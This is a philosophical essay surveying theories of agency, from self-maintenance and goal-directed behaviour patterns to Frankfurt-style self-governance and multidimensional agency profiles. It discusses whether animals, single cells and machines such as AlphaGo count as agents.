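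Their definition also has trouble with failed actions. It counts a change in the interaction as adaptive only if it helps maintain some of the system's processes. A lioness that chases a zebra and misses has used energy and gained no food. Read strictly, the definition seems to imply that her chase was not an action, although the normativity condition was supposed to allow for failure. A natural repair is to require only that behaviour of this kind usually helps maintain those processes.

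### The salmon and the soldier

Nahas lists several apparent counterexamples to the view that all goals serve the agent's continued existence. Salmon swim upriver to spawn and die from the effort, animals under extreme stress injure themselves, and some people kill themselves. He also includes activities such as whistling, which neither help nor hinder the agent's continued existence.

Whistling is the easiest to explain, since it might help indirectly, as play often does. That explanation won't work for the salmon, but Corti notes that some defenders extend closure to the relations between generations. The dying salmon would then be helping to maintain a larger system of parents and offspring. This makes sense of spawning but attributes the goal to the lineage, and if the salmon is an agent, we want to know what the salmon itself is trying to do.

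Self-sacrifice is harder still to explain as self-maintenance. When a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, the explosion destroys his habits along with his body, so his act can maintain neither. It would therefore not help defenders to appeal to his web of habits and say that he acts to remain the loyal comrade he has always been.

The repair that helped with the lioness gets the soldier's goal wrong. Soldiers who protect one another usually live longer, so his act is of a kind that usually helps those who do it. This may explain why he is disposed to protect his comrades, but it doesn't make his own survival the goal of the act. The lioness fails by her own standard when the zebra escapes, whereas the soldier succeeds by his if his comrades live, even though he has failed completely to maintain himself.

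As Nahas points out, the theory gives self-maintenance two roles, claiming that only self-maintaining systems have goals and that their goals are always, in the end, to maintain themselves. The best response is to keep only the first claim. The soldier is then no longer a counterexample. He can have goals because he is a living thing that must keep itself going, and one of his goals can be that other people survive.

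But then we can no longer use closure to identify an agent's goals, and we need another way. Nahas proposes that agents pursue a way of life, made up of many goal-directed activities that fit together over the life cycle. Spawning is clearly part of a salmon's way of life, though it is less clear how suicide could be part of a person's. His proposal also builds on a theory that treats the pursuit of goals as something we can observe and need not derive from anything more basic. It therefore gives up trying to explain goals by processes that have none, though the hope of doing so was much of the appeal of starting from self-maintenance.

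### Could a machine qualify?

The theory doesn't exclude machines in principle. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a system needn't be alive to be an agent, though being alive is sufficient, at least when an organism must regulate its interactions to stay alive. Agency depends on how a system is organised, and the processes that sustain one another could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits.

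Existing robots don't qualify, because their parts don't produce one another. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery is low, but if it gets stuck under a sofa, it stops, and it works again as soon as someone charges it. Barandiaran and colleagues also exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as a program that maximises a score its engineers have chosen. Barandiaran and Almendros have since applied the three conditions to language models.

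Barandiaran also sets robots aside because they depend on people to design and maintain them. This is not a good reason by itself, since a newborn kitten also depends on others to stay alive, and a working protocell designed and built by chemists could meet all three conditions. The better reason is that a robot's activity does not produce the robot. A machine that made its own components and replaced them before they wore out might well be an agent on this theory. Mossio and Bich think closure is highly unlikely outside biology, but that doesn't make it impossible.

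Robots might achieve this kind of agency sooner through habits. In 2009 Barandiaran and colleagues described self-maintaining behaviour as an almost unexplored line of research, and researchers have since simulated simple robots whose patterns of movement persist only if the robots keep repeating them. In these simulations, though, the self-maintaining thing may be the pattern rather than the robot, which again raises Nahas's question about who owns the goal.

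It is also doubtful that an agent has to maintain itself. Imagine that a rat in a maze stopped needing food and its cells stopped wearing out, but it still felt hungry and ran to wherever it expected to find cheese. It would behave as before, and it is hard to believe that it would no longer be acting. Defenders of the self-maintenance requirement could reply that the rat would still have to maintain its habits. But even if its habits became permanent, it would still turn left because it expected cheese on the left, and turn right if it saw someone move the cheese to the right. Its ancestors' need to eat explains why it looks for food, but we don't seem to need to know that to see that it is after the cheese.

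## Agency as a pattern captured by explaining behaviour through goals

We can tell what the rat is after just by watching it turn towards wherever it has seen the cheese. Some philosophers think that having a goal is little more than behaving in this way. On their view, a system is an agent because of a pattern in what it does, and would do, across many circumstances.

Two features make up the pattern. A system shows persistence if it reaches the same end despite disturbances, and plasticity if it can reach that end by different routes or from different starting points. A rat going down a corridor towards some cheese shows persistence if it sets off again after somebody carries it back, and plasticity if it finds the corridor blocked and takes another route.

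Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, traces these ideas to mid-twentieth-century philosophers such as Ernest Nagel. One of Nagel's examples was that the body keeps the water in human blood at about 90% whether we drink too much or too little. To exclude cases like a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, Nagel adopted Gerd Sommerhoff's requirement that, roughly, the disturbance and the response must be able to vary independently. Okasha calls this requirement somewhat obscure. The marble fails it because the push that sends the marble up the side of the bowl also puts it where gravity will pull it back. Drinking a litre of water, however, makes our kidneys work harder only because our bodies have a way of responding to it.

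An experimenter can find out what a system's goal is by changing its circumstances. Larry Wright's example was freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water each day. He thought that experiments with artificial light could establish that their goal is to keep the light around them constant. The benefit is different, and Okasha suggests that it is probably avoiding predators. This approach easily separates what an organism seeks from what it needs, which the self-maintenance view has trouble doing.

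### Cheetahs, bacteria and honey

Denis Walsh and Fermín Fulda base a general account of agency on persistence and plasticity. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda explains it with three concepts. A system's repertoire is the range of responses it can make. Its affordances are the features of its situation that help or hinder it, as glucose helps a bacterium that can digest it. A goal is a state that the system tends to reach and maintain, persistently and plastically, by using responses from its repertoire that suit its affordances.

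A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left if the gazelle jumps left and right if it jumps right. Fulda generalises this into two claims about what a system with a goal would do, other things being equal. If the goal had required a different response, the system would have made that response. With a different goal, the system would have done what that goal required.

A biologist can also explain why a bacterium swims towards glucose by describing its receptors and flagella. Fulda objects that this leaves something out, because if that mechanism had failed, the bacterium might have used another. A complete causal explanation could include the back-up mechanisms too, but it would only list them, without identifying what they have in common, which is that each gets the bacterium to its food.

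Fulda defines goals, repertoires and affordances in terms of one another, which looks circular. He defends this by comparing agency with viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. The same theory describes how honey and water flow, although they consist of different molecules, and it doesn't specify how many molecules a fluid must have. It defines viscosity together with other large-scale properties. Fulda thinks viscosity is real because it is indispensable to the theory, and that goals are real for the same reason. This is a fair defence as long as the three concepts together yield predictions that could turn out false, as they do for the cheetah.

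Fulda has more difficulty with machines. He counts only systems with goals of their own as agents, and holds that missiles and thermostats get their goals from their designers. But a missile follows a swerving aircraft much as a cheetah follows a gazelle, so the pattern of behaviour can't show that only the cheetah has goals of its own. Fulda proposes to identify agents by their behaviour first, and then use closure, the mutual dependence of an organism's processes, to explain how that behaviour is physically possible. If closure must also determine whether a system's goals are its own, his account has the same problems as the self-maintenance view.

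### Control from inside

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, agree that persistence and plasticity are the marks of a goal, but deny that they are enough for agency. They think a thing with a goal moves within a larger structure, or "field", that directs it. A dung beetle uses polarised light from the sky to walk away from a dung pile without circling back, and beetles got lost when experimenters blocked their view of the sky. Babcock and McShea attribute a minimal goal even to a rock falling down a well, since gravity directs it to the bottom. The rock is not an agent to any real degree because it controls no part of itself.

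Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers who move away from a beach. A current carries one of them out although she swims against it. The other swims out to escape some noisy children. Only the second swimmer's wants control her movement. They conclude that agency is control of a system by structures inside it, and that it comes in degrees. A bacterium has a little, a beetle has more because it contains more layers of control, and a human has more still. They accept that a hurricane has some agency, because its rotating winds direct its eye.

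On this account, a bacterium has more agency when there is no food nearby to guide it, even though it then swims aimlessly and will eventually starve. Babcock and McShea welcome this result, arguing that organisms thrive by giving up some of their agency to their surroundings. But the mistake in this account is to equate freedom from outside influence with control. What a driver sees of the road influences her steering at every bend, yet she has more control over the car than a blindfolded driver.

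Requiring that behaviour be controlled from inside also doesn't explain why shivering isn't something a person does. Shivering is controlled from inside, by a part of the brain that directs the muscles, and Babcock and McShea say that the systems regulating a beetle's internal physiology add to its agency.

### The intentional stance

Dennett started from three ways to predict what a thing will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle take the physical stance and predict its next move from the state of its circuits. She could also take the design stance and rely on how its program is supposed to work. In practice she will take the intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. She will assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and will look for its best move.

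Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is, by definition, an intentional system. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes this definition and worries that it makes agency depend largely on the observer. He proposes treating the stance's success as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't the ability itself. Physicists believe in gravity because they need it to explain how things move, but they don't think gravity consists in its usefulness.

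List thinks we have strong evidence that a system is an agent when we can't adequately explain its behaviour without treating it as one. For example, we can't explain why people vote as they do or turn up for work by describing their neurons. List sees no need to call a thermostat or a simple chess computer an agent, because we can explain what it does in other ways. We can describe the chess computer, for instance, as a device that turns each board position into the next by a fixed rule.

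List adds that a machine might be so complex that explaining its behaviour without goals becomes impractical, and that we should then treat it as we treat people. But what is practical depends on who is explaining. The weather is also too complex for us to follow in detail, and that is no evidence that it has goals. Better evidence would be a pattern that we can capture by explaining behaviour through goals but not by explaining it mechanically. A being that could track every particle in a cheetah would predict each turn, but without the concept of a goal it would not notice that countless different movements would all have brought the cheetah closer to the gazelle. Dennett argued that such a being would miss something real.

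### Options and control

List's main subject is free will, for which he sets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: the system can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

Only the first is required to be an agent. But List argues that anything that meets the first also meets the second, because when we explain an action by a goal, we assume that the system had options and chose one because of the goal.

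List thinks a system can have options even if physics is deterministic. Suppose a woman in a café likes tea and coffee equally. Her brain could be in any of a vast number of physical states that fit this description. If determinism is true, each state leads to only one drink, but some lead to tea and others to coffee. Her psychological state therefore leaves both open, and List holds that this is the level of description that matters for choice. This kind of openness isn't enough for choice, though, because describing a coin as "spinning" also leaves heads and tails open, and the coin doesn't choose between them. List can reply that nobody needs to treat the coin as an agent to explain how it lands. In that case, the woman differs from the coin mainly because she meets his first condition, that explaining a system's behaviour requires treating it as an agent.

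An intention to raise one's arm in a vote causally controls the movement only if the arm would not have gone up without the intention, and would still have gone up with it in other, similar circumstances. Like Shepherd's definition of control, this probably excludes the frightened climber but not the man who reliably blushes at his own intention to blush.

### Agent or device?

Computer scientists have tried to make these ideas exact. Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison of stances into a statistical test. They ask how well two sets of hypotheses predict a system's behaviour. A "device" hypothesis is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" hypothesis is a goal that the system pursues more or less efficiently. If the two sets start out equally probable, then

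P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability that the agent hypotheses together give to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the probability that the device hypotheses give to it.

They tried this on a triangle moving about a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ different fixed rules. As an agent, it is trying to reach one of the balloons but sometimes makes a wrong move. Their results imply the following odds:

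| What the triangle does | Better hypothesis | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The blue balloon is hard to reach, so even a clumsy path to it is good evidence of a goal. The test classifies the random path as that of a device mainly because it allows only two kinds of explanation, and neither fits that path well.

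On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. The device hypotheses predict this path better if an agent must keep the same goal throughout. When Orseau and colleagues let agents change their goals occasionally, the agent hypotheses predict it much better. The result therefore depends on which hypotheses we consider, as in any statistical comparison.

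A deeper difficulty arises if we consider every rule a computer could follow. One such rule is to work out the best way to reach the blue balloon and then do it. A device that follows this rule behaves exactly like an agent, so no amount of evidence can raise the odds in favour of "agent" above a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to rules that take a long time to compute. This may work, but then the difference between an agent and a device depends partly on how efficiently we can describe them.

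### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* criticises this test for considering only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. The paper instead tests whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, which excludes the rock.

The paper's main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3.

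Now suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. Going left now gives it a 0.7 chance of getting the cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese will switch. It should also switch if they leave the cheese on the right but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If they make both changes, it should go right again. A mouse that did all this would be responding to where its movements lead, not just to the sight of a particular square.

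In an everyday example from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green, so he would probably water less if his grass needed less water. They regard adaptation as a matter of degree, and ask how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change. They add other dimensions, such as how many options a system has and how consistently it pursues a goal. A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. For example, AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is more consistent than a human but has far fewer options.

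### The thermostat again

A thermostat set to 20 degrees passes Fulda's two tests, at least in a small range of circumstances. If someone had opened a window and the room had needed more heating to stay at 20, the thermostat would have supplied it. If someone had set it to 22, it would have done what that required.

Outside this range it fails, as the thermostat wired to a cooling unit did. Switching off is in a thermostat's repertoire, but it can't select that response when switching on no longer warms the room. This failure counts against it, though it would be unfair to fault it for not closing the window, which is outside its repertoire, just as we don't blame a cheetah for not flying after a bird.

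Animals have limits of this kind too. In the traditional story, the digger wasp inspects her burrow again every time someone moves her cricket. So the wasp differs from the thermostat in degree, though the difference may be large.

### Is agency too cheap?

If persistence and plasticity were enough for agency, there would be agents almost everywhere. Nagel's own example, the regulation of water in the blood, shows both, but it isn't something a person does. Fulda finds agency in white blood cells that chase bacteria, in DNA repair and even in protein folding, though a protein settling into a stable shape seems uncomfortably like a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl.

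List's view is more restrictive. He distinguishes actions from digestion and reflexes on the grounds that only actions depend on a person's mental states. This correctly excludes shivering, but it brings back the standard theory's requirement of beliefs and desires, which those who start from patterns of behaviour had hoped to avoid.

Kagan and colleagues object to relying on behaviour at all, since very different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that proposes moves, can play at a high level without looking ahead, by a fixed mapping from positions to moves. Orseau and colleagues say that it strongly invites the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its numerical settings. Kagan and colleagues would deny that it could be an agent, because its own activity never changes the mapping. The definition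 in *Discovering Agents* would exclude it too, since the network would keep choosing the same moves if someone changed the rules so that the usual winner lost.

The network is skilled at Go, and its goal explains more of its moves than any short mechanical description could, but only while the rules stay the same. This gives us good reason to also test systems in circumstances where their actions have different effects. Doing so sets a stricter standard for agency without requiring us to look inside the system.

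### Does agency depend on the observer?

Slime mould, a single-celled organism with no brain, can find the shortest path through a maze to food, and if researchers cut that path, it finds the next best one. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, thinks scientists in different fields would describe this differently. A control theorist would see a minimal agent made of feedback loops, and a developmental biologist would see many parts of the mould pursuing goals together. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that it is an agent, because it doesn't represent a goal. Hallgren concludes that when we call something an agent, we are compressing its behaviour for a particular purpose, not discovering a property it has.

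But these scientists would agree about what the mould does when someone cuts its path. They might also disagree about whether it learns from one maze to the next, but an experiment could settle that. The rest of their disagreement is largely about how to use the word "agent".

Abel and colleagues argue more systematically that nothing is an agent except relative to a frame of reference. They take four conditions for agency, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on an observer's arbitrary choice: where to draw the system's boundary, which causal variables to consider, which goals count as meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Together these choices make up the frame of reference.

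Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which we may or may not count a stick as part of the person using it. That is true, but the person and the person with the stick are different systems. We can ask whether each is an agent, and the answer for one doesn't make the answer for the other arbitrary. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may be a special case, and they rest their argument on all four conditions.

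*Discovering Agents* concedes that the choice of variables matters. If we record which square the mouse is on but leave out the cheese, the mouse will seem to have the goal of being on the right-hand square. When someone moves the cheese, the mouse changes sides. This shows that the smaller model was wrong about the mouse's goal, and so that some choices of variables are better than others.

The problem of meaningful goals seems harder. Abel and colleagues point out that we could credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Neither goal predicts what the rock does when circumstances change. A rock in a hollow will not climb over the rim to continue downhill, and if someone paints it to look like a loaf of bread, it will not remove the paint. We could also describe any system as indifferent between all outcomes, but this is consistent with every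 possible behaviour and so doesn't predict what the system will do.

A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, while its rule stays the same. Whether this counts as adaptation depends on whether the word means a change in output or a change in the rule.

So the choices that Abel and colleagues describe mostly determine which question we are asking, and the answer then depends on the system. They are right that nothing in nature fixes how wide a range of circumstances a system must cope with to count as an agent. In the same way, whether we call a man of 180 centimetres tall depends on whom we compare him with, even though his height is a fact about him alone.

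## What full rational autonomy adds to basic agency

A rat can want cheese and be good at getting it, but as far as anyone knows it never wishes that it cared less about cheese. People often have such wishes, and sometimes they act on them. A smoker trying to quit may throw away her cigarettes in the morning because she knows she will want one in the evening. Philosophers disagree about what this ability to govern oneself consists in, and whether a creature that has it acts in a different way from one that doesn't.

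### Three addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, explained the ability by the structure of a person's desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is about one's own desires. Frankfurt used "will" for the desire that moves someone to act, or would if she acted.

Someone has a second-order volition only if she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her. Some second-order desires do not meet this condition. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better. The doctor does not want to take the drug, and he might sensibly put it out of his reach before the craving starts. Frankfurt thought nothing could be a person without second-order volitions, and he called an agent that has none a "wanton".

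Frankfurt described three addicts, all with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he gives in, it makes sense for him to say that he took the drug against his will. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him even if he didn't want it to. But Frankfurt held that he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, since he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

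All three addicts guide their hands as they take the drug, so all three are agents under Frankfurt's later account of guidance. They differ in their attitudes towards their own motives. Frankfurt classed all very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons, and perhaps some adults too. A wanton might reason expertly about how to get whatever he wants most, but he never asks whether to want it.

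### Wanting and valuing

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, questioned why a second-order desire should have any special authority, since it is only one more desire. The unwilling addict wants his craving to lose, but he could be as indifferent to whether that wish is fulfilled as the wanton is to which of his cravings wins. A third-order desire would raise the same problem. Frankfurt had already argued that a person can end the series by identifying herself "decisively" with one of her first-order desires, which leaves no further question to ask. Watson answered that this is either arbitrary or an admission that a desire's authority comes from the person's commitment to it rather than from its order.

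Watson replaced the distinction between orders of desire with one between wanting and valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, though he sees no value in doing it. A person's values, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge that one action is best, all things considered. She acts freely to the extent that these judgements determine what she does. The addict is unfree because his craving moves him regardless of what he judges best. Watson thought that animals, as we normally conceive of them, have appetites and perhaps passions but no values, so their wants can't conflict with their values.

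He also thought Frankfurt had misdescribed how people make up their minds. A woman who wonders whether to visit her sick brother thinks about her brother and the long drive, not about which of her desires should move her. Once she decides to go, she wants her desire to go to prevail over her desire to stay home, but she wants this because she has already decided to go.

This is a more natural description than Frankfurt's, and it helps explain why values have authority. A person can reject any one of her values, but only on the basis of others, and if she gave them all up she would have no point of view from which to judge anything. But a person's judgement doesn't always represent her point of view. Suppose a man calmly concludes that the sensible job is the better one, then turns it down and takes the job he loves, without regret. Watson's account implausibly implies that he has failed to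 govern himself.

### A desire in the role of the agent

In 1992 Velleman used worries of this kind to argue against the standard theory. A person can seemingly always disown the attitudes that cause her to act, as the unwilling addict disowns his craving. Velleman concluded that she may not take part in an action herself even when such attitudes cause it. If so, the standard theory describes only defective actions and misses what he called "human action par excellence".

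Velleman looked for an attitude that does what we ordinarily think the agent does, which is to assess her motives and support some of them, so that he wouldn't have to treat the agent as a special kind of cause. It also had to be an attitude that she couldn't disown. He chose the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When the smoker sees that she has better reason to refrain, this desire strengthens her wish to refrain. If she wonders whether to get rid of the desire, she has to consider whether there is a good reason to do so, which means that it is still moving her.

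This argument shows that she can't reject the desire by reasoning, but not that the desire is her, or even that it speaks for her. A deeply anxious man may be unable to think about his anxiety without it affecting his thoughts, but we wouldn't conclude that his anxiety plays the role of the agent. In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby thinks we should stop looking for an agent among the workings of the mind and recognise the agent's place in the world.

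Bratman agrees with Velleman that the standard theory leaves self-government unexplained, but he doesn't think the explanation requires an attitude that nobody could disown. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he starts from the fact that adult humans reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and see themselves as agents who persist over time. He combines these features in the notion of a self-governing policy, which settles in advance which desires a person will treat as reasons when she deliberates.

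A man with a quick temper might have a policy of giving no weight to his wish to get even. When a colleague insults him, he still feels the wish but ignores it when deciding how to reply. Bratman argues, for two reasons, that such a policy represents where the man himself stands. It determines what counts as a reason in his deliberation, and it helps connect his thoughts and actions over the years, which is part of what makes him the same person throughout. He can still reconsider the policy.

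This gives Bratman a better answer to Watson than Frankfurt had, because the policy gets its authority from its role in the man's life rather than from its rank. But a policy can have that role without seeming to be the person's own, as when a daughter organises her whole career around a rule she absorbed from a domineering father and has never dared to question. It also seems possible to govern oneself without settled policies, as when someone who has none thinks hard and refuses a bribe on a single occasion.

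### Instincts and principles

Christine Korsgaard gives self-government an even larger role. On her view, an animal's instincts determine what it sees as something to seek or avoid, and how it responds. A gazelle sees a lion as something to run from. The gazelle did not choose this response, but its flight is still its own action, because its instincts make it the kind of animal it is.

Humans are aware of what inclines them to act, so they can ask whether it gives them a reason to act. A frightened woman in a burning theatre can ask whether her fear is a good reason to run. Once she has asked, instinct no longer determines what she does, and she needs a principle, such as helping anyone she can reach before she leaves. Korsgaard holds that by acting on principles a person makes herself into a single agent and not just a set of competing impulses, and calls this self-constitution.

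Korsgaard thinks that people keep themselves in existence as agents by acting, much as an animal keeps itself in existence by eating and breathing, though it must already exist to do either. This is her reply to the objection that the woman would already have to be an agent in order to make herself into one. Korsgaard denies that there is an earlier self who makes the woman an agent.

McDonald objects that Korsgaard's account doesn't leave enough room for responsibility for immoral or imprudent acts, and suggests that Kantians should consider building on Frankfurt's view instead. If good principles are what unify an agent, a man who acts on bad ones seems to be less of an agent, and so less responsible for what he does. Korsgaard can say that a bad action is still an action, as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. That works for someone who gives in to temptation, but less well for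 a swindler who patiently carries out a fraud over ten years, since his life may be as unified as anyone's.

### Excellent agency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a family of theories that contrast full-fledged action with "mere activity". Mele's reply to Velleman, reported in the encyclopedia's entry on agency, counts against treating this contrast as the boundary of agency. Mele points out that agents deliberate, decide and act, while desires do none of these things, so a desire can play the role of the agent only metaphorically. The agent is simply the human being who acts. The unwilling addict still takes part in what he does, though in a defective way, and his struggle doesn't show otherwise.

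On Mele's view, the standard theory was only meant to explain what it is to act intentionally. Philosophers might extend it to explain what makes some agents self-controlled, wholehearted or autonomous, but the fact that it doesn't already do so is no objection to it. Mele seems right that the addict, unlike the climber whose hands open in fright, acts intentionally, since he has to find a dealer, agree a price and prepare the dose.

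McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, adds that Velleman and Bratman are wrong to appeal to reflection to supply the agent they think the standard theory leaves out. Giraffes and black bears start and control their own movements, and so does a person who reaches for food without reflecting. Either the standard theory already captures the agent in these simple cases, and so doesn't leave her out, or it leaves her out even here, and adding reflection won't fix the problem.

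Separating agency from self-government in this way may create a problem. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* argues that if the two are unconnected, we can't explain why agency matters to questions about what we ought to do. Mele could accept that self-government is what matters to those questions and still hold that bears act.

### Does reason add to agency or transform it?

Mele and McAdam's arguments fit an additive view, on which a self-governing person has the same basic agency as other animals, plus the ability to reflect on it. Frankfurt's account suggests the same view, because he thought that people share first-order desires with animals and form second-order desires about those desires. The view is plausible because infants reach for things long before they can assess their reasons, and the ability to assess reasons presumably evolved in animals that could already act. Adults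 can also temporarily lose much of this ability by getting drunk and still act.

Matthew Boyle argues instead that reason transforms the capacities that people seem to share with other animals. Plants and animals both take in nourishment, for example, but an animal does so by perceiving food and moving towards it. This is a different way of feeding, not a plant's way with movement added. Boyle thinks wanting something is likewise different in a creature that can ask what reasons there are to want it.

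Boyle argues that if a person's desires were like a dog's, they would reach her reason only as pushes in one direction or another. She could notice a push and predict what it would make her do, but it would not make anything seem worth doing to her. Yet when the woman at the bus stop wants to stop the bus, she already sees some point in stopping it. Boyle also argues that the additive view splits a person into an animal that wants things and a rational supervisor that watches over it, and then can't explain why they are one subject.

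A defender of the additive view can answer the first argument with Watson's squash player, whose urge to hit his opponent is just a push. Boyle could say that this is a rational capacity exercised badly, much as a mistake in arithmetic is still an exercise of the ability to calculate. The argument about unity is weaker, because the additive view seems to allow enough unity. When a woman wants a cigarette but disapproves of wanting it, both attitudes draw on the same memories and beliefs and compete to move the same hand.

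But the facts about evolution and infancy do not refute Boyle's view. Even if people must be able to move themselves before they can reflect, learning to reflect might change how they move themselves.

*Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill 2001) defends a position between the two. Suppose Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows what the kiss is for, but not why a kiss should console him. When she works out why, she carries on kissing him, but now partly because she sees that it makes sense. Butterfill thinks her action is now of a different kind, although her purpose and movements have not changed.

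Butterfill bases this on a dispute about what makes something the reason for an action. Some philosophers say it is the action's function, and others say it is the agent's state of mind. He thinks each side is right about one kind of action. When a rat presses a lever to get sugar solution, the function of pressing explains why it should press, and the rat doesn't need the concept of a reason. When someone acts because she sees a reason as a reason, her state of mind determines why she acts.

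If Butterfill is right, awareness of reasons changes even simple actions like a kiss, as we would expect on Boyle's view. But people also do many things unreflectively. Someone who sprints for the last bus may not know whether she is running to reach it before it leaves or to make the driver notice her and wait. Boyle could point out that she can still be asked why she ran, but that doesn't show that her ability to answer affected her running. Without evidence that it did, Butterfill's mixed view seems the most plausible of the three.

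### Profiles instead of a ladder

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of agency, from involuntary behaviour through the goal-directed activity of Frankfurt's spider to intentional action and then autonomous action. The capacities behind them don't form a single scale, however, because a creature can be strong in one and weak in another. Frankfurt's clever wanton, for example, plans superbly but never assesses his desires.

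Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* therefore describes each system by a profile with five dimensions. The scheme is meant mainly for comparing machines but also covers living things. The table applies it to a cat and to a woman with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but can move only her eyes.

| Dimension | What raises a system's score | Cat | Woman with locked-in syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|
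| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations and, at the high end, choosing actions by the expected value of their outcomes | At least minimal | High |
| Autonomy | Starting its own activity and learning from the world instead of relying on built-in knowledge | High | High |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anyone else's help | High | Almost none |
| Planning | Learning which steps lead to a goal, and planning further ahead | At least minimal | High |
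| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them | Low or none | High |

In Dung's scheme, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The cat scores higher than the woman on efficacy but lower on planning and intentionality, so neither has more agency overall, whereas a ladder from basic agency to full rational autonomy would put her above the cat.

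Dung uses "autonomy" to mean independence from outside intervention, which a cat has plenty of, and not full rational autonomy. The dimension closest to full rational autonomy is intentionality, on which the woman scores high. Frankfurt also held that someone can lose the freedom to do what she wants while her will remains as free as before.

Her low score for efficacy makes it doubtful whether that dimension measures agency at all. A cat shut in a carrier can't affect much, but it hasn't become less of an agent. Efficacy may partly measure a creature's opportunities rather than its capacity to act.

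Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Three of these roughly match Dung's. They list learning and the weighing of expected outcomes separately, while Dung treats the first as part of autonomy and the second as advanced goal-directedness. They omit efficacy. They also leave self-reflection and self-regulation by norms to a further list of more sophisticated capacities, so their seven scores would mostly not reflect the woman's main advantage over the cat in Dung's scheme.

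The two schemes also differ over how the dimensions are related. Dung holds that every dimension requires some minimal goal-directedness, but that otherwise a system could score high on any one and low on the rest. Chai and Railton's capacities depend more on one another. For instance, expectation combines representation with goals to assign values to possible actions. Chai and Railton give a sponge larva a low agency profile because it can't plan, but still count it as an agent because it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to attach itself.

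If Boyle is right, having a goal is a different thing in a creature that can ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. A profile might hide this important difference by giving a cat and a person the same score for goal-directedness. The scores could still be useful, just as we can compare the speeds of a dolphin and a horse even though one swims and the other runs.

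## Whether single cells guide what they do

Most accounts of agency count cats and people as agents, but they disagree about single-celled organisms. Under the standard theory, a bacterium without beliefs or desires is not an agent. When it swims towards food, it may count as one under Burge's whole-organism criterion, and it does count as one under Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions and Fulda's tests of persistence and plasticity. Biologists understand this swimming in more detail than almost any other behaviour, so the disagreement can't come mainly from ignorance of how it works.

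### Runs and tumbles

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims by rotating thin helical filaments called flagella. Atlas of Science's *How bacteria swim* explains that each filament has a rotary motor at its base, which usually runs on the flow of protons into the cell. While the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a nearly straight "run". When some motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" on the spot, then sets off in a new, more or less random direction. A run typically lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

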